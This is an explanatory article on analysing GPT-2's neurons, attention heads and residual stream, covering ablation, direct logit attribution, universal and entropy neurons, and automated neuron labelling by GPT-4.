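# Analysing GPT-2's neurons, attention heads and residual stream with automated explanations

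## The parts of GPT-2 and what an explanation of one part claims

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2019. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. Radford, Wu and colleagues describe four versions of different sizes in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They trained all four on about eight million documents that Reddit users had linked to. OpenAI later published the weights, which are the numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. Anyone can therefore run GPT-2, record every intermediate number it computes, and overwrite any of them to see the effect.

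Mechanistic interpretability studies a network's internals to work out how it arrives at its output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as dividing the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing it. In automated explanation, a second language model forms the hypothesis. It receives text on which a part of GPT-2 is active and writes a short description of that part, called a label.

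Researchers still try many of these methods first on GPT-2, although far stronger models exist. The *Model Selection Guide*, one practitioner's advice on choosing a model for interpretability work, gives two reasons: researchers have studied GPT-2 more than any other model, and it runs quickly even without a graphics card. Many tools are also available for it. Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page lists six public releases of sparse autoencoders (separate networks that split an activation vector into a few directions from a large set) for the smallest version alone. Because GPT-2's weights do not change, a researcher in 2026 can rerun a measurement from 2021 and should get the same number.

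The guide also lists as drawbacks that the architecture is old and that OpenAI never released snapshots from the middle of training. Researchers who need such snapshots, or several copies of the model, use replicas that others trained to the same design. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) uses replicas trained from five different random starting points, so its percentages describe models built like GPT-2 and only indirectly the weights that OpenAI published.

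### From a token to a prediction

Take GPT-2 small, the smallest version. It accepts up to 1,024 tokens at a time from a vocabulary of 50,257. For the token $t_i$ at position $i$, the model looks up a vector of 768 numbers in its embedding matrix $W_E$ and adds a second vector that depends only on the position:

$$x_i^{0} = W_E[t_i] + W_P[i]$$

This is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps for each token position. Twelve layers then update it. Every layer makes two additions, one from its attention heads and one from its MLP (multi-layer perceptron, the part that contains the neurons):

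$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{12} \text{head}_h(i)$$

$$x_i^{\text{next}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}\big(\text{LN}(x_i^{\text{mid}})\big)$$

LN stands for layer normalisation. GPT-2 applies it to a copy of the residual stream just before each attention or MLP step, and the stream itself passes by untouched. The operation subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and then rescales and shifts each entry by learned amounts $\gamma$ and $\beta$:

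$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

An attention head is the only component that moves information between positions. From the normalised vector at its own position $i$ it computes a query of 64 numbers, and from the normalised vector at every position $j$ up to and including $i$ it computes a key of the same length. Dot products of query and key, divided by $\sqrt{64}$ and passed through a softmax, become weights $A_{ij}$ that are positive and sum to one. The head then adds up transformed copies of the vectors at those positions in proportion to the weights. Leaving out bias terms,

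$$\text{head}_h(i) = \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W^h_O W^h_V\, \text{LN}(x_j)$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the weights $A$, which determine where a head reads from, can be studied separately from the product $W_O W_V$, which determines what it copies. They also show why heads can be considered one at a time. Code usually stacks the results of all the heads in a layer and multiplies them by one large matrix, but if that matrix is split into one block per head, the same computation can be written as a sum of independent outputs.

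The MLP works on one position at a time. It has 3,072 neurons in each layer of GPT-2 small. Each neuron has an input vector $w_{\text{in}}$, a bias $b$ and an output vector $w_{\text{out}}$, and its activation is a single number:

$$a = \text{GELU}\big(w_{\text{in}} \cdot \text{LN}(x) + b\big)$$

GELU is a smooth switch, $\text{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An input of 3 comes out as nearly 3, an input of −3 comes out as roughly −0.004, and the output never falls below about −0.17. What the neuron adds to the residual stream is

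$$a \cdot w_{\text{out}}$$

and the MLP's whole output is the sum of these contributions over its neurons, plus a constant. The direction of $w_{\text{out}}$ is the same on every text. Only the multiplier changes.

After the twelfth layer, GPT-2 applies a final layer normalisation and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives a score, or logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. GPT-2's unembedding matrix is the transpose of its embedding matrix.

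Since every step in the stream is an addition, the final vector is the sum of the starting embedding, the output of every head, the contribution of every neuron, and some constants. Explaining GPT-2 part by part depends on this sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use it to write the logits as a sum of contributions from the components.

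There is little reason to expect any single number in the residual stream to mean anything by itself. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Neurons can't be rotated this way because GELU acts on each one separately. Researchers can therefore at least hope to label neurons and heads one by one, but in the residual stream they first have to find the directions worth labelling.

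### How many parts there are

Radford and colleagues give the number of layers and the width of the residual stream for each version of GPT-2, and the *Model Selection Guide* gives the number of attention heads. The MLP in each layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. The totals come from multiplying these figures.

| Version | Parameters | Layers | Width | Heads per layer | Neurons per layer | All heads | All neurons |
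|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 124 million | 12 | 768 | 12 | 3,072 | 144 | 36,864 |
| Medium | 355 million | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 4,096 | 384 | 98,304 |
| Large | 774 million | 36 | 1,280 | 20 | 5,120 | 720 | 184,320 |
| XL | 1.5 billion | 48 | 1,600 | 25 | 6,400 | 1,200 | 307,200 |

(Older papers give the small version 117 million parameters. That was a miscount, which OpenAI later corrected.)

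If a person needs five minutes to read a neuron's most informative excerpts and write a line about it, labelling every neuron would take 3,072 hours for GPT-2 small, about a year and a half of full-time work, and 25,600 hours for GPT-2 XL, or close to thirteen years. These estimates don't include time to check the labels. OpenAI cited this problem of scale when it had GPT-4 label every neuron of GPT-2 XL in 2023, and it had in mind much larger networks, with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. A patient team could go through the attention heads by hand because there are far fewer of them, although each head takes longer because its behaviour involves pairs of positions and not just single tokens.

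### Units that respond to several things

A one-line label fits best when a unit responds to one sort of thing, but many units seem to respond to several apparently unrelated things. Researchers call such units polysemantic. For example, some single neurons in image models respond to both dice and poetry. Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads have the same problem.

The best-known explanation for why one neuron responds to several unrelated things is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a network has four neurons and six features, and each feature activates a different pair of neurons. Four neurons form exactly six pairs, so when only one feature is present, the active pair identifies it. But each neuron belongs to three pairs, so neuron 1 responds to three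 unrelated features. Features that appear together can also be ambiguous. If the features for pairs 1–2 and 3–4 are both present, all four neurons activate, just as they would for 1–3 and 2–4. The scheme therefore works only if features seldom occur at the same time.

Polysemanticity is an observed property of units, and superposition is one theory of what causes it. Neurons could also be polysemantic in a network that has no more features than neurons, for example if it represents two features as different combinations of the same two neurons. The cause matters for labelling because a suitable rotation would then give every feature its own axis, whereas no rotation can do this under superposition. Researchers still dispute how many of GPT-2's neurons are truly polysemantic and how many have a single meaning that nobody has yet described.

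The residual stream is more crowded than any MLP layer. In GPT-2 small, 36,864 neurons write into a vector of 768 numbers, or 48 neurons per dimension. GPT-2 XL has 192 neurons per dimension. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues expected such bottlenecks to be unusually hard to interpret.

### Changing a part and measuring the effect

Ablating a unit means replacing its activation during a run and comparing the model's predictions before and after. The replacement can be zero, the unit's average over a body of text, or its value on another passage. This choice matters more for some units than for others. If a neuron is near zero on most tokens, setting it to zero on those tokens changes little. But a head's attention weights always sum to one, so it nearly always adds something to the residual stream, and zeroing it also removes any constant amount that later layers depend on.

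*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) studies neurons that fire on the same inputs in separately trained copies of the model. It zeroes their outputs and measures how much the model's predictions change using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they differ. Zeroing these neurons changed the predictions, most of all in the early layers, while zeroing the remaining neurons had little effect. This is evidence that the shared neurons matter to the model's predictions, but it doesn't show what they contribute, because ablation measures only how much the predictions change.

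An interchange intervention tests more specifically what information an activation carries. The researcher runs GPT-2 on "The capital of Italy is" and saves the activation of one unit at one position. They then run it on "The capital of France is" and replace that unit's activation at the matching position with the saved one. If the prediction shifts from Paris towards Rome, the activation carried information about which country the sentence names, and later layers used it. If the prediction doesn't change, either the unit did not carry that information or the rest of the network did not depend on that unit for it. The result holds for the pairs of sentences tested, so how much it shows depends on which pairs the researcher chose.

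Both interventions require running the model. The direct effect of a vector on the logits, its product with the unembedding, can come from the weights alone. For a neuron it is

$$a \cdot (W_U\, w_{\text{out}})$$

and the bracket is a fixed list of 50,257 numbers that shows which tokens the neuron pushes up and which it pushes down whenever it fires. (Only differences within the list count, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities as they were.) *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) defines this technique, direct logit attribution, for heads and for single neurons alike. The word "direct" is a real restriction. A neuron in layer 3 also alters what every later layer reads, and the product with $W_U$ leaves all of that out. Only in the last MLP layer is there nothing further downstream except the final normalisation.

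That final normalisation is the other difficulty. The method assumes that the step from residual stream to logits is linear, and it is only approximately so. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) still introduces the decomposition with the proviso that it ignores layer normalisation. Part of the trouble is easy to repair. Elhage and colleagues observe that subtracting the mean and multiplying by $\gamma$ are fixed linear operations, which one can fold into the unembedding. With $u_t$ for the row of $W_U$ that belongs to token $t$, and $\bar v$ for the mean of the entries of $v$, a vector $v$ in the final stream then contributes

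$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\; u_t \cdot \big(\gamma \odot (v - \bar v)\big)$$

to the logit of $t$. Skipping the repair can change which tokens a vector appears to promote. *VISIT* (2023) converted GPT-2's residual-stream vectors to token probabilities before and after the layer normalisation that precedes attention, and found that function words such as "the" and "not" lost the most probability in passing through it, while content words such as "Microsoft" gained.

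The division by $\sigma$ is harder to deal with. Because $\sigma$ is one positive number per position, it cannot reorder the tokens that a given vector promotes, but the same vector has a larger effect at positions where $\sigma$ is smaller. $\sigma$ also depends on the whole stream, including $v$. Ferrando and colleagues treat the step as linear on the condition that $\sigma$ stays constant, but some neurons have their effect by changing $\sigma$. For example, a neuron's output vector may be nearly perpendicular to every row of the unembedding, so that its direct effect is close to zero on all tokens. If the neuron fires strongly enough to raise $\sigma$ from 10 to 12.5, every gap between logits shrinks by a fifth. A token whose logit was 5 above another's, making it about 148 times as probable, is now only 4 above and about 55 times as probable. Gurnee and colleagues found a small set of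 neurons in their GPT-2 replicas that work through the final normalisation in this way, making the whole distribution flatter or sharper. Direct logit attribution with $\sigma$ held fixed would miss them.

### Three claims in one label

Suppose the label of a neuron is "commas". A reader can take that word to claim three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The input claim is that commas make the neuron fire. Recorded activations can settle whether this is true, provided the text includes plenty of commas on which the neuron might have stayed inactive. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron that is active almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma, which is about as precise as such claims get. Saying that this neuron fires on commas would be slightly wrong, because it fires on the token after the comma.

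The output claim is about how the neuron changes the prediction when it fires. OpenAI conceded that its labels leave this out, and gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. Such a neuron might raise the probability that a capital letter comes next, or it might advance a running count of sentences, and the same label would fit both. Better activation data couldn't distinguish them, because $w_{\text{in}}$ and $b$ determine when a neuron fires, while $w_{\text{out}}$ determines what it adds. If $w_{\text{out}}$ were replaced with random numbers and the same text run again, the neuron's own activations would be identical, but its effect on everything after it would be completely different. Another of the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues describe lowers the probability of years (whole numbers between 1700 and 2050), but knowing this effect doesn't reveal on which texts it occurs.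 Supporting an output claim requires measuring the neuron's direct effect on the logits or performing an intervention.

The exclusivity claim is that the neuron does nothing else. Few labels state it, but people rely on it whenever they act on a label. Someone who deletes a neuron to remove one behaviour assumes that it has no other function, and someone who treats its firing as an alarm assumes that nothing else sets it off. In the example with four neurons and six features, a label that names one of neuron 1's three features is true as an input claim but false as an exclusivity claim. A single counterexample can refute exclusivity, but no finite body of text can prove it. The passages on which a neuron fires hardest, which researchers look at most often, give little evidence about exclusivity, because a neuron may fire hardest on commas and still spend most of its activity, at lower levels,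 on something else.

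## What a neuron responds to and what it writes

Researchers study a neuron by looking for the text on which it fires and working out which next tokens its output vector makes more or less likely. People did both by hand before anyone used a language model to label neurons.

### What makes a neuron fire

Most analyses begin with top-activating excerpts. A researcher runs the model over a large body of text, records the neuron's activation at every token, and reads the passages where it was highest. Neuroscope, a website by Neel Nanda, shows the top 20 excerpts for individual neurons in GPT-2.

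Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, studied 160 randomly chosen neurons of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They cut every training sentence off after each word in turn, and for each neuron they kept the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that at least three of the 25 shared. They found at least one for every neuron and 3.6 on average, so a one-line label would have left out part of what they saw, even among each neuron's strongest activations. In the lower nine layers the patterns were mostly shallow; one neuron's excerpts all ended in the word "substitutes". In the higher layers, the excerpts more often shared a subject, such as television shows, and had no wording in common.

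And the strongest activations are a tiny sample. Gurnee and colleagues recorded their neurons on 100 million tokens, so a top 20 would be one token in five million. To see what a neuron does the rest of the time, they looked at the whole distribution of the values that go into GELU. Two statistics describe its shape. With $\mu$ for the mean of the values $z$ and $\sigma$ for their standard deviation,

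$$\text{skew} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3\right], \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right]$$

A neuron that responds to one rare thing should be off almost always and strongly on occasionally, which gives its activations a large skew and kurtosis. If its activations instead follow a bell curve, which has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3, the neuron is probably adding up many weak influences, and its top excerpts show only one end of the range.

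We can use a neuron's input weights to study what it responds to without running the model on any text. The dot product of $w_{\text{in}}$ with a token's embedding shows how far that token alone would push the neuron towards firing. This is most useful in the earliest layers, because in later layers the residual stream at each position contains much more than the token's embedding, and the dot product ignores the rest.

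### MLP layers as key-value memories

A neuron's output is usually interpreted by analogy with a key-value memory, which compares an input with a set of stored keys and returns a mixture of the values whose keys match best. Geva and colleagues pointed out that an MLP layer has almost the same form. A neuron's input weights act as a key, its output vector acts as the value, and its activation sets how much of that value goes into the mixture. A standard key-value memory passes the matches through a softmax, so their weights add up to a fixed total, whereas any number of neurons can be fully active at once. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, from 2025, still introduces the MLP in these terms.

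If the analogy holds, a neuron's value should promote the tokens that tend to follow the text matching its key. Geva and colleagues multiplied each output vector by the unembedding and checked whether the highest-scoring token was the one that came next in the neuron's top excerpt. In the lower ten layers it almost never was. From layer 11 upwards the rate of agreement rose to 3.5%, against 0.0004% for a random guess. The test is hard because it requires an exact match out of about 270,000 words. Some neurons did much better, including one whose top token was "each" and for which 68% of the top 50 excerpts continued with that word.

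*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) examines the output vectors of 120 neurons in GPT-2 small, ten from each layer. Graduate students looked at the 30 tokens that each vector promoted most and searched for patterns shared by at least four of them. One list included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi". Overall, 37% of the tokens fitted a pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread, so people find some patterns even in random lists. The difference was proportionally larger for patterns of meaning, at 24.9% against 4%. The students may well have missed some patterns, because they saw the tokens without context and many were fragments of words.

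The lists were less informative for a whole layer than for single neurons. When the students read a layer's summed output, 46% of the tokens fitted a pattern, but most of these were function words and punctuation. Excluding function words and punctuation, the figure was 11.8%.

Geva and colleagues also tested the lists causally. They picked ten neurons whose lists contained words such as "safe" and "thank", and held their activations at 3 while GPT-2 continued prompts known to draw out toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text (its perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3). So the lists were at least partly right about how these neurons affect the output when they are active. The experiment doesn't show when the neurons become active on their own, because the researchers set the activations by hand.

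### The neuron that promotes " an"

GPT-2 has to predict " a" or " an" before it has produced the word that determines which is correct. (The leading space is part of the token.) *We found an neuron in GPT-2*, a 2023 post by Miller and Neo, traces part of that prediction to a single neuron.

Miller and Neo could not easily get GPT-2 small to predict " an", so they moved to GPT-2 Large. Their text began "I climbed up the pear tree and picked a pear." and went on "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". GPT-2 Large gave " an" a probability of 64%. With "lemon" in place of "apple", it preferred " a". They then made interchange interventions, copying activations from the apple run into the lemon run, and measured how much of the difference came back:

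$$\text{recovery} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{lemon}}}{d_{\text{apple}} - d_{\text{lemon}}}$$

where $d$ is the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a". Copying the activation of neuron 892 in layer 31 (counting layers from zero) recovered 50%. Copying the whole MLP layer recovered 49%, so the other 5,119 neurons in that layer added nothing on balance.

In Neuroscope's top 20 excerpts, the neuron fired most strongly on tokens just before " an". To check whether this held beyond the top 20, Miller and Neo ran about ten million tokens of varied text through the model. The higher the neuron's activation, the more often " an" was GPT-2's first choice, and at the highest activations it always was. The trend was noisy at lower activations. This correlation is weaker evidence of what the neuron responds to than it looks, because the neuron helps produce it by raising the probability of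 " an". GPT-2's predictions are also a poor guide to where " an" occurs in the text, since it was the model's first choice only 1,500 times but occurred 12,000 times.

What the neuron writes is clearer than what it responds to. Its output vector has a far higher dot product with the vector for " an" than with that of almost any other token, and the few other outliers include " An" and "An". No other neuron in GPT-2 Large has an output vector that matches " an" as closely, though several come fairly close and may promote " an" in other texts.

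"Promotes ' an'" is therefore a well-supported label for what the neuron does. What activates it is harder to identify. The excerpts have little in common except the next word, which isn't in the neuron's input. The neuron must be responding to information about the coming noun that earlier layers have computed. The interventions suggested that information about "apple" reaches the last position through the attention heads of layer 26, but Miller and Neo say they have no full account of how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an".

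They also searched for more neurons of this kind using only the weights. The neuron that best matched " though" turned out to promote " however" as well, and its activation tracked " though" only loosely. So they required the neuron and token to be each other's best match. The five neurons that scored highest on this test all had activations that tracked their tokens closely. Miller and Neo warn that the match may not always work, since attention heads can promote the same token and later layers can cancel what a neuron writes.

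### Neurons that recur across training runs

Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that appear again when the model is retrained from scratch, rather than picking neurons that look interesting, which reveals little about the rest. They took one of their five replicas of GPT-2 medium and computed the correlation between each of its neurons' activations and those of every neuron in the other four.

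With tens of thousands of candidates, some neuron will correlate fairly well by chance. To allow for this, they multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, which gives the same number of units but makes each one a mixture of many neurons. The score of neuron $i$, its excess correlation, is the average over the other replicas $m$ of the best match among real neurons minus the best match among mixtures:

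$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_{j}\, \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_{j}\, \bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\right)$$

They called a neuron universal if its score was above 0.5. In the medium replica, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) were universal, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small. They had no principled reason for choosing 0.5, and the share depends a good deal on the threshold. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, which used replicas of the small model and a slightly different comparison, reported 11.3% at a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% at 0.6. It also followed the replicas through training and found that more than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next.

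Neurons with low universality may still be meaningful, because two networks could represent the same features but divide them differently among their neurons. The universal neurons' activations had high skew and very high kurtosis, as one would expect of a neuron that responds to one rare thing, while most other neurons' activations were close to a bell curve.

Gurnee and colleagues sorted the universal neurons with several hundred automatic tests. Each test is a yes-or-no property of a token, such as containing a digit or being a plural noun. If a fraction $\beta$ of tokens have the property $y$, the score is the share of the variance of the activations $v$ that disappears once one knows $y$:

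$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

Each neuron in the largest family fires on one particular word or word fragment. These neurons are mostly in the first two layers. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron responds to the letter itself and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. The embedding already encodes which token is present, but Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons extend it, for instance by separating a word that stands alone from the same letters inside a longer word. This fits Nanda's guess, which Miller and Neo quote, that later layers of GPT-2 small get a token's identity mostly from the first MLP layer's output.

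Other neurons, most common in layers 4 to 6, respond to the previous token. Others, in layers 0 to 2, respond only to a token's position in the text. The tests also found neurons for plurals, negation and verb forms throughout the network. Topic neurons were harder to test for automatically, and Gurnee and colleagues believe they missed many. The ones they found include separate neurons for places in Canada, Japan and Latin America.

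Many universal neurons seemed to have near-duplicates in the same model, including 105 that fire at the start of a text, but very few had duplicate weights. One explanation is that the neurons respond to the same common feature but to different rarer ones. A label based on the common feature would then be correct but incomplete for each neuron.

Gurnee and colleagues then ran their tests on the output side, replacing the activations with the list of token scores $W_U w_{\text{out}}$. The shape of that list separates three kinds of neuron, which they call prediction, suppression and partition neurons. If a neuron raises the scores of 10 tokens in every 1,000 by the same amount and leaves the rest unchanged, the list has a kurtosis of about 98 and a skew of about 10. If it lowers those ten scores instead, the kurtosis is the same and the skew is about −10. If it raises half the vocabulary and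 lowers the other half, the kurtosis is only 1. They found a prediction neuron that raises the tokens for years, a suppression neuron that lowers every token containing an opening bracket, and a partition neuron that raises tokens beginning with a space relative to all others.

Prediction neurons become common after about the middle of the network, and suppression neurons take over in the last few layers. This corrects the earlier conclusion of Geva and colleagues that a token becomes the top prediction mainly because a few strong neurons promote it, and usually loses first place because other tokens overtake it. They did, however, see strong negative scores in the final layers. Suppression neurons fire more often when the next token is one of those they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues think a neuron that suppresses years fires when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that several neurons,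 some promoting years and others suppressing them, give a better-calibrated estimate than one could.

### Splitting one output vector into several

A list of promoted tokens is easy to label when its kurtosis is high. Most neurons have no such list, and one reason may be that several short lists are mixed together. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, tried to separate them with a method called ROTATE.

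They start from a neuron's weight vector $w$ and look for a nearby vector $v$ of the same length whose token scores $z$ have a higher kurtosis. The search minimises

$$-\lambda \log\big(1+\text{Kurt}(z)\big) + \big(1 - \cos(w, v)\big)$$

The first term rewards a list dominated by a few tokens, and the second penalises $v$ for pointing away from the original neuron. Without the second term, the search would find whichever direction in the whole space has the most extreme list. Once the search has found a vector, called a vocabulary channel, the method masks the tokens that stand out in its list and searches again, 50 times for each weight vector. The search uses no text and doesn't run the model.

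To test whether the channels are real parts of the neuron, they removed one channel from the input weights and ran the model on text. The activation dropped towards zero on passages that matched that channel and hardly changed on the neuron's other passages. For output vectors, they had the model turn the vector into words before and after removing a channel. Removing a channel made its tokens 87 to 90% rarer, while removing a different channel made them slightly more common.

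They also combined the channels into descriptions of whole neurons. On passages ranked 100th to 500th by activation, a language model judge preferred these to descriptions written from top-activating text in 63 to 69% of comparisons. On the strongest passages, the combined descriptions nearly tied with a baseline that used both top excerpts and promoted tokens. This is plausible because a description written from a neuron's peak activations should fit those best. The channels come from the weights alone, but the model that described each one also saw passages on which the channel was active, so the comparison was not purely between weights and text.

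Avrahamy and colleagues tested ROTATE on the newer models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They say it also works for the simpler MLP design that GPT-2 uses, but report no results for GPT-2.

### Neurons that act without favouring any token

Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons whose main effect does not show up in the token list. Some of them control attention heads. A head's attention weights always sum to one, so it can't attend to nothing. Instead, heads often switch off in practice by putting nearly all their attention on the first token of the text. A head copies the same vector from that token on every text, and in the median head of the medium replica, this vector is 19.4 times smaller than what the head copies from other tokens.

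A neuron can cause this by writing a vector that makes the head's query match the first token's key. To find candidates, Gurnee and colleagues computed this match for every pair of neuron and head:

$$h = w_{\text{out}} \cdot \big(W_Q^{\top}\, k_{\text{first}}\big)$$

The best candidates were tested by deleting a neuron's contribution from what one head reads at one position and leaving it in place everywhere else. Deleting neuron 3594 of layer 4 from the input of head 0 in layer 5 made the head attend less to the first token and increased the head's output, so the neuron had been suppressing that output.

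Gurnee and colleagues found the neurons that work through the final layer normalisation by searching for large weights. Training penalised such weights, so they expected neurons with unusually large ones to be important. Neuron 945 in the last layer of the medium replica had the 15th largest weights in the model, but its scores over the vocabulary varied less than any other neuron's. When they forced its activation up, the standard deviation $\sigma$ in the final normalisation rose sharply and the prediction became less certain, while the order of the tokens barely changed. They named it an entropy neuron, after the measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. A neuron in the previous layer has an output vector pointing in almost the opposite direction and makes the prediction more certain. They cautioned that forcing an activation up does not establish that the model uses the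 neuron this way on ordinary text, and that in some cases a higher activation had the opposite effect.

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this on natural text in models including OpenAI's GPT-2 small. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss twice, once normally and once with $\sigma$ held at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in the last layer, the two results were about the same. For six entropy neurons, holding $\sigma$ fixed removed a large part of the change in loss, and in some cases nearly all of it.

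They also worked out how a large output vector can have little direct effect on the logits. The residual stream's 768-dimensional space can be split into perpendicular directions, ranked by how strongly the unembedding amplifies each. From about the 755th direction on, the amplification drops almost to zero. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into these last dozen or so directions, where even a large vector has almost no direct effect on any token. The vector still adds to the spread of the residual stream, and so raises $\sigma$.

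The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 small, number 2378 in the last layer, acts as a hedge against confident errors. When Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at its average, the model did slightly better on tokens it already predicted correctly and much worse where it was confidently wrong. For example, after the fragment "Mes", the model confidently but wrongly expected "otherapy", and the neuron was active and reduced the loss.

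Repeated text can activate the neuron. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 the same 100 tokens twice in a row. The model became very confident on the second pass, where it could copy from the first. Capping neuron 2378 at its first-pass average made the model even more confident, reducing its entropy by up to 70%. When they disabled three induction heads, which are attention heads that find the earlier copy and continue it, the neuron's activation fell almost to its first-pass level. At least for repeated text, then, the neuron fires when the induction heads have found a repetition, and it makes the model less sure of the continuation.

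The same researchers describe token-frequency neurons, which raise or lower the logit of each token in the vocabulary according to how common it is. They studied these neurons mainly in Pythia, a family of models whose training text is public, and found them in GPT-2 small too. One Pythia neuron promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones. To an annotator, the top 30 tokens on such a neuron's list would probably look unrelated. The pattern appears only when one compares the whole list with the frequency of every token.

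## How a language model writes a label for a neuron

In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI showed GPT-4 the text on which a neuron of GPT-2 XL fired most strongly and asked it for a short explanation of the neuron (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, 2023). They repeated this for all 307,200 neurons. Researchers had previously done this reading by hand. Most later methods keep the same outline and change one part, such as the evidence given to the explainer (the model that writes the label) or how the final label is chosen.

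### From excerpts to a label

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure, using OpenAI's code. GPT-2 XL processes 60,000 random excerpts of its training data, each 64 tokens long, and the program records every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, the program then picks the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token. (*Automated Interpretability*, class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), gives 50,000 excerpts and the top 20 instead.) These high-activation excerpts produced better labels than random ones, because a random excerpt often contains nothing that makes the neuron fire.

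Raw activations are decimals, and their range differs from neuron to neuron. The program therefore converts each activation $a$ to a whole number from 0 to 10, using the neuron's maximum $a_{\max}$:

$$\tilde a = \left\lfloor 10 \cdot \frac{\max(a,\,0)}{a_{\max}} \right\rfloor$$

The half-brackets mean rounding down. Here is a made-up neuron whose maximum is 6.2:

| Token | Raw activation | Number in the prompt |
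|---|---|---|
| She | −0.08 | 0 |
| walked | −0.11 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.7 | 1 |
| miles | 6.2 | 10 |
| before | 1.3 | 2 |
| lunch | −0.15 | 0 |

The explainer receives the first and last columns, one token per line, with a tab between the token and its number. If the neuron's other excerpts include "add 3 cups of flour" and "a 60 watt bulb", with high numbers on "cups" and "watt", the obvious label is "units of measurement".

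The prompt also contains a few worked examples, each a record of another neuron followed by a suitable label. These show the explainer the format and the kind of answer wanted. Lee and colleagues measured the average prompt at 2,338 tokens, so labelling every neuron in GPT-2 XL takes about 718 million prompt tokens. The five excerpts contain only 320 tokens of text, but the numbers, tabs and line breaks make them about four times as long.

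The language model usually writes a short phrase, such as "words related to retail and stores" for neuron 546 in the first layer.

The made-up record also shows how a sensible label can be wrong. The neuron could fire on a unit only when a number comes before it, and stay inactive on "miles from anywhere". All five excerpts contain a number, so "units of measurement" would fit them but still be too broad. Bills and colleagues noticed overly broad labels during their project. If the neuron also fired on dates at a third of its maximum, no date would reach the top five, so the label would leave dates out. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) argue that most labelling methods have this bias towards the strongest activations, and that explaining those alone is not enough. The record also doesn't show which next tokens the neuron promotes, so the label doesn't cover its output.

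*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons and found that even the most confident labels had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

### Variants from the original project

Bills and colleagues tried to correct labels by having GPT-4 propose possible counterexamples, running these through GPT-2 XL, and having GPT-4 revise the label based on the activations. For the made-up neuron, GPT-4 might propose "The house was miles from anywhere". If the neuron's activation on "miles" were 0, GPT-4 could narrow the label to "units of measurement after a number". OpenAI reports that revision raised the labels' simulation scores. A simulation score is usually the correlation between the neuron's real activations and those a second model predicts from the label alone. Revision can narrow labels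 that are too broad, but only if GPT-4 proposes a sentence on which the label fails.

The team also tried explaining neurons from their weights. Instead of the excerpts, the explainer can read a list of the tokens whose embeddings best match the neuron's input weights, or a list of the tokens that its output vector promotes most. Neither list depends on which text the researchers ran, so neither is biased towards the strongest activations. The output list also shows which tokens the neuron promotes, which an activation record does not. But the input list is a good guide only in the earliest layers.

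GPT-4 also wrote labels from the top entries in a lookup table of the neuron's average activation on each token. The table covers all of the neuron's activity, weak and strong, but discards context. The made-up neuron's entry for "miles" would average its activations in "12 miles" and "miles from anywhere", so the label would again be too broad.

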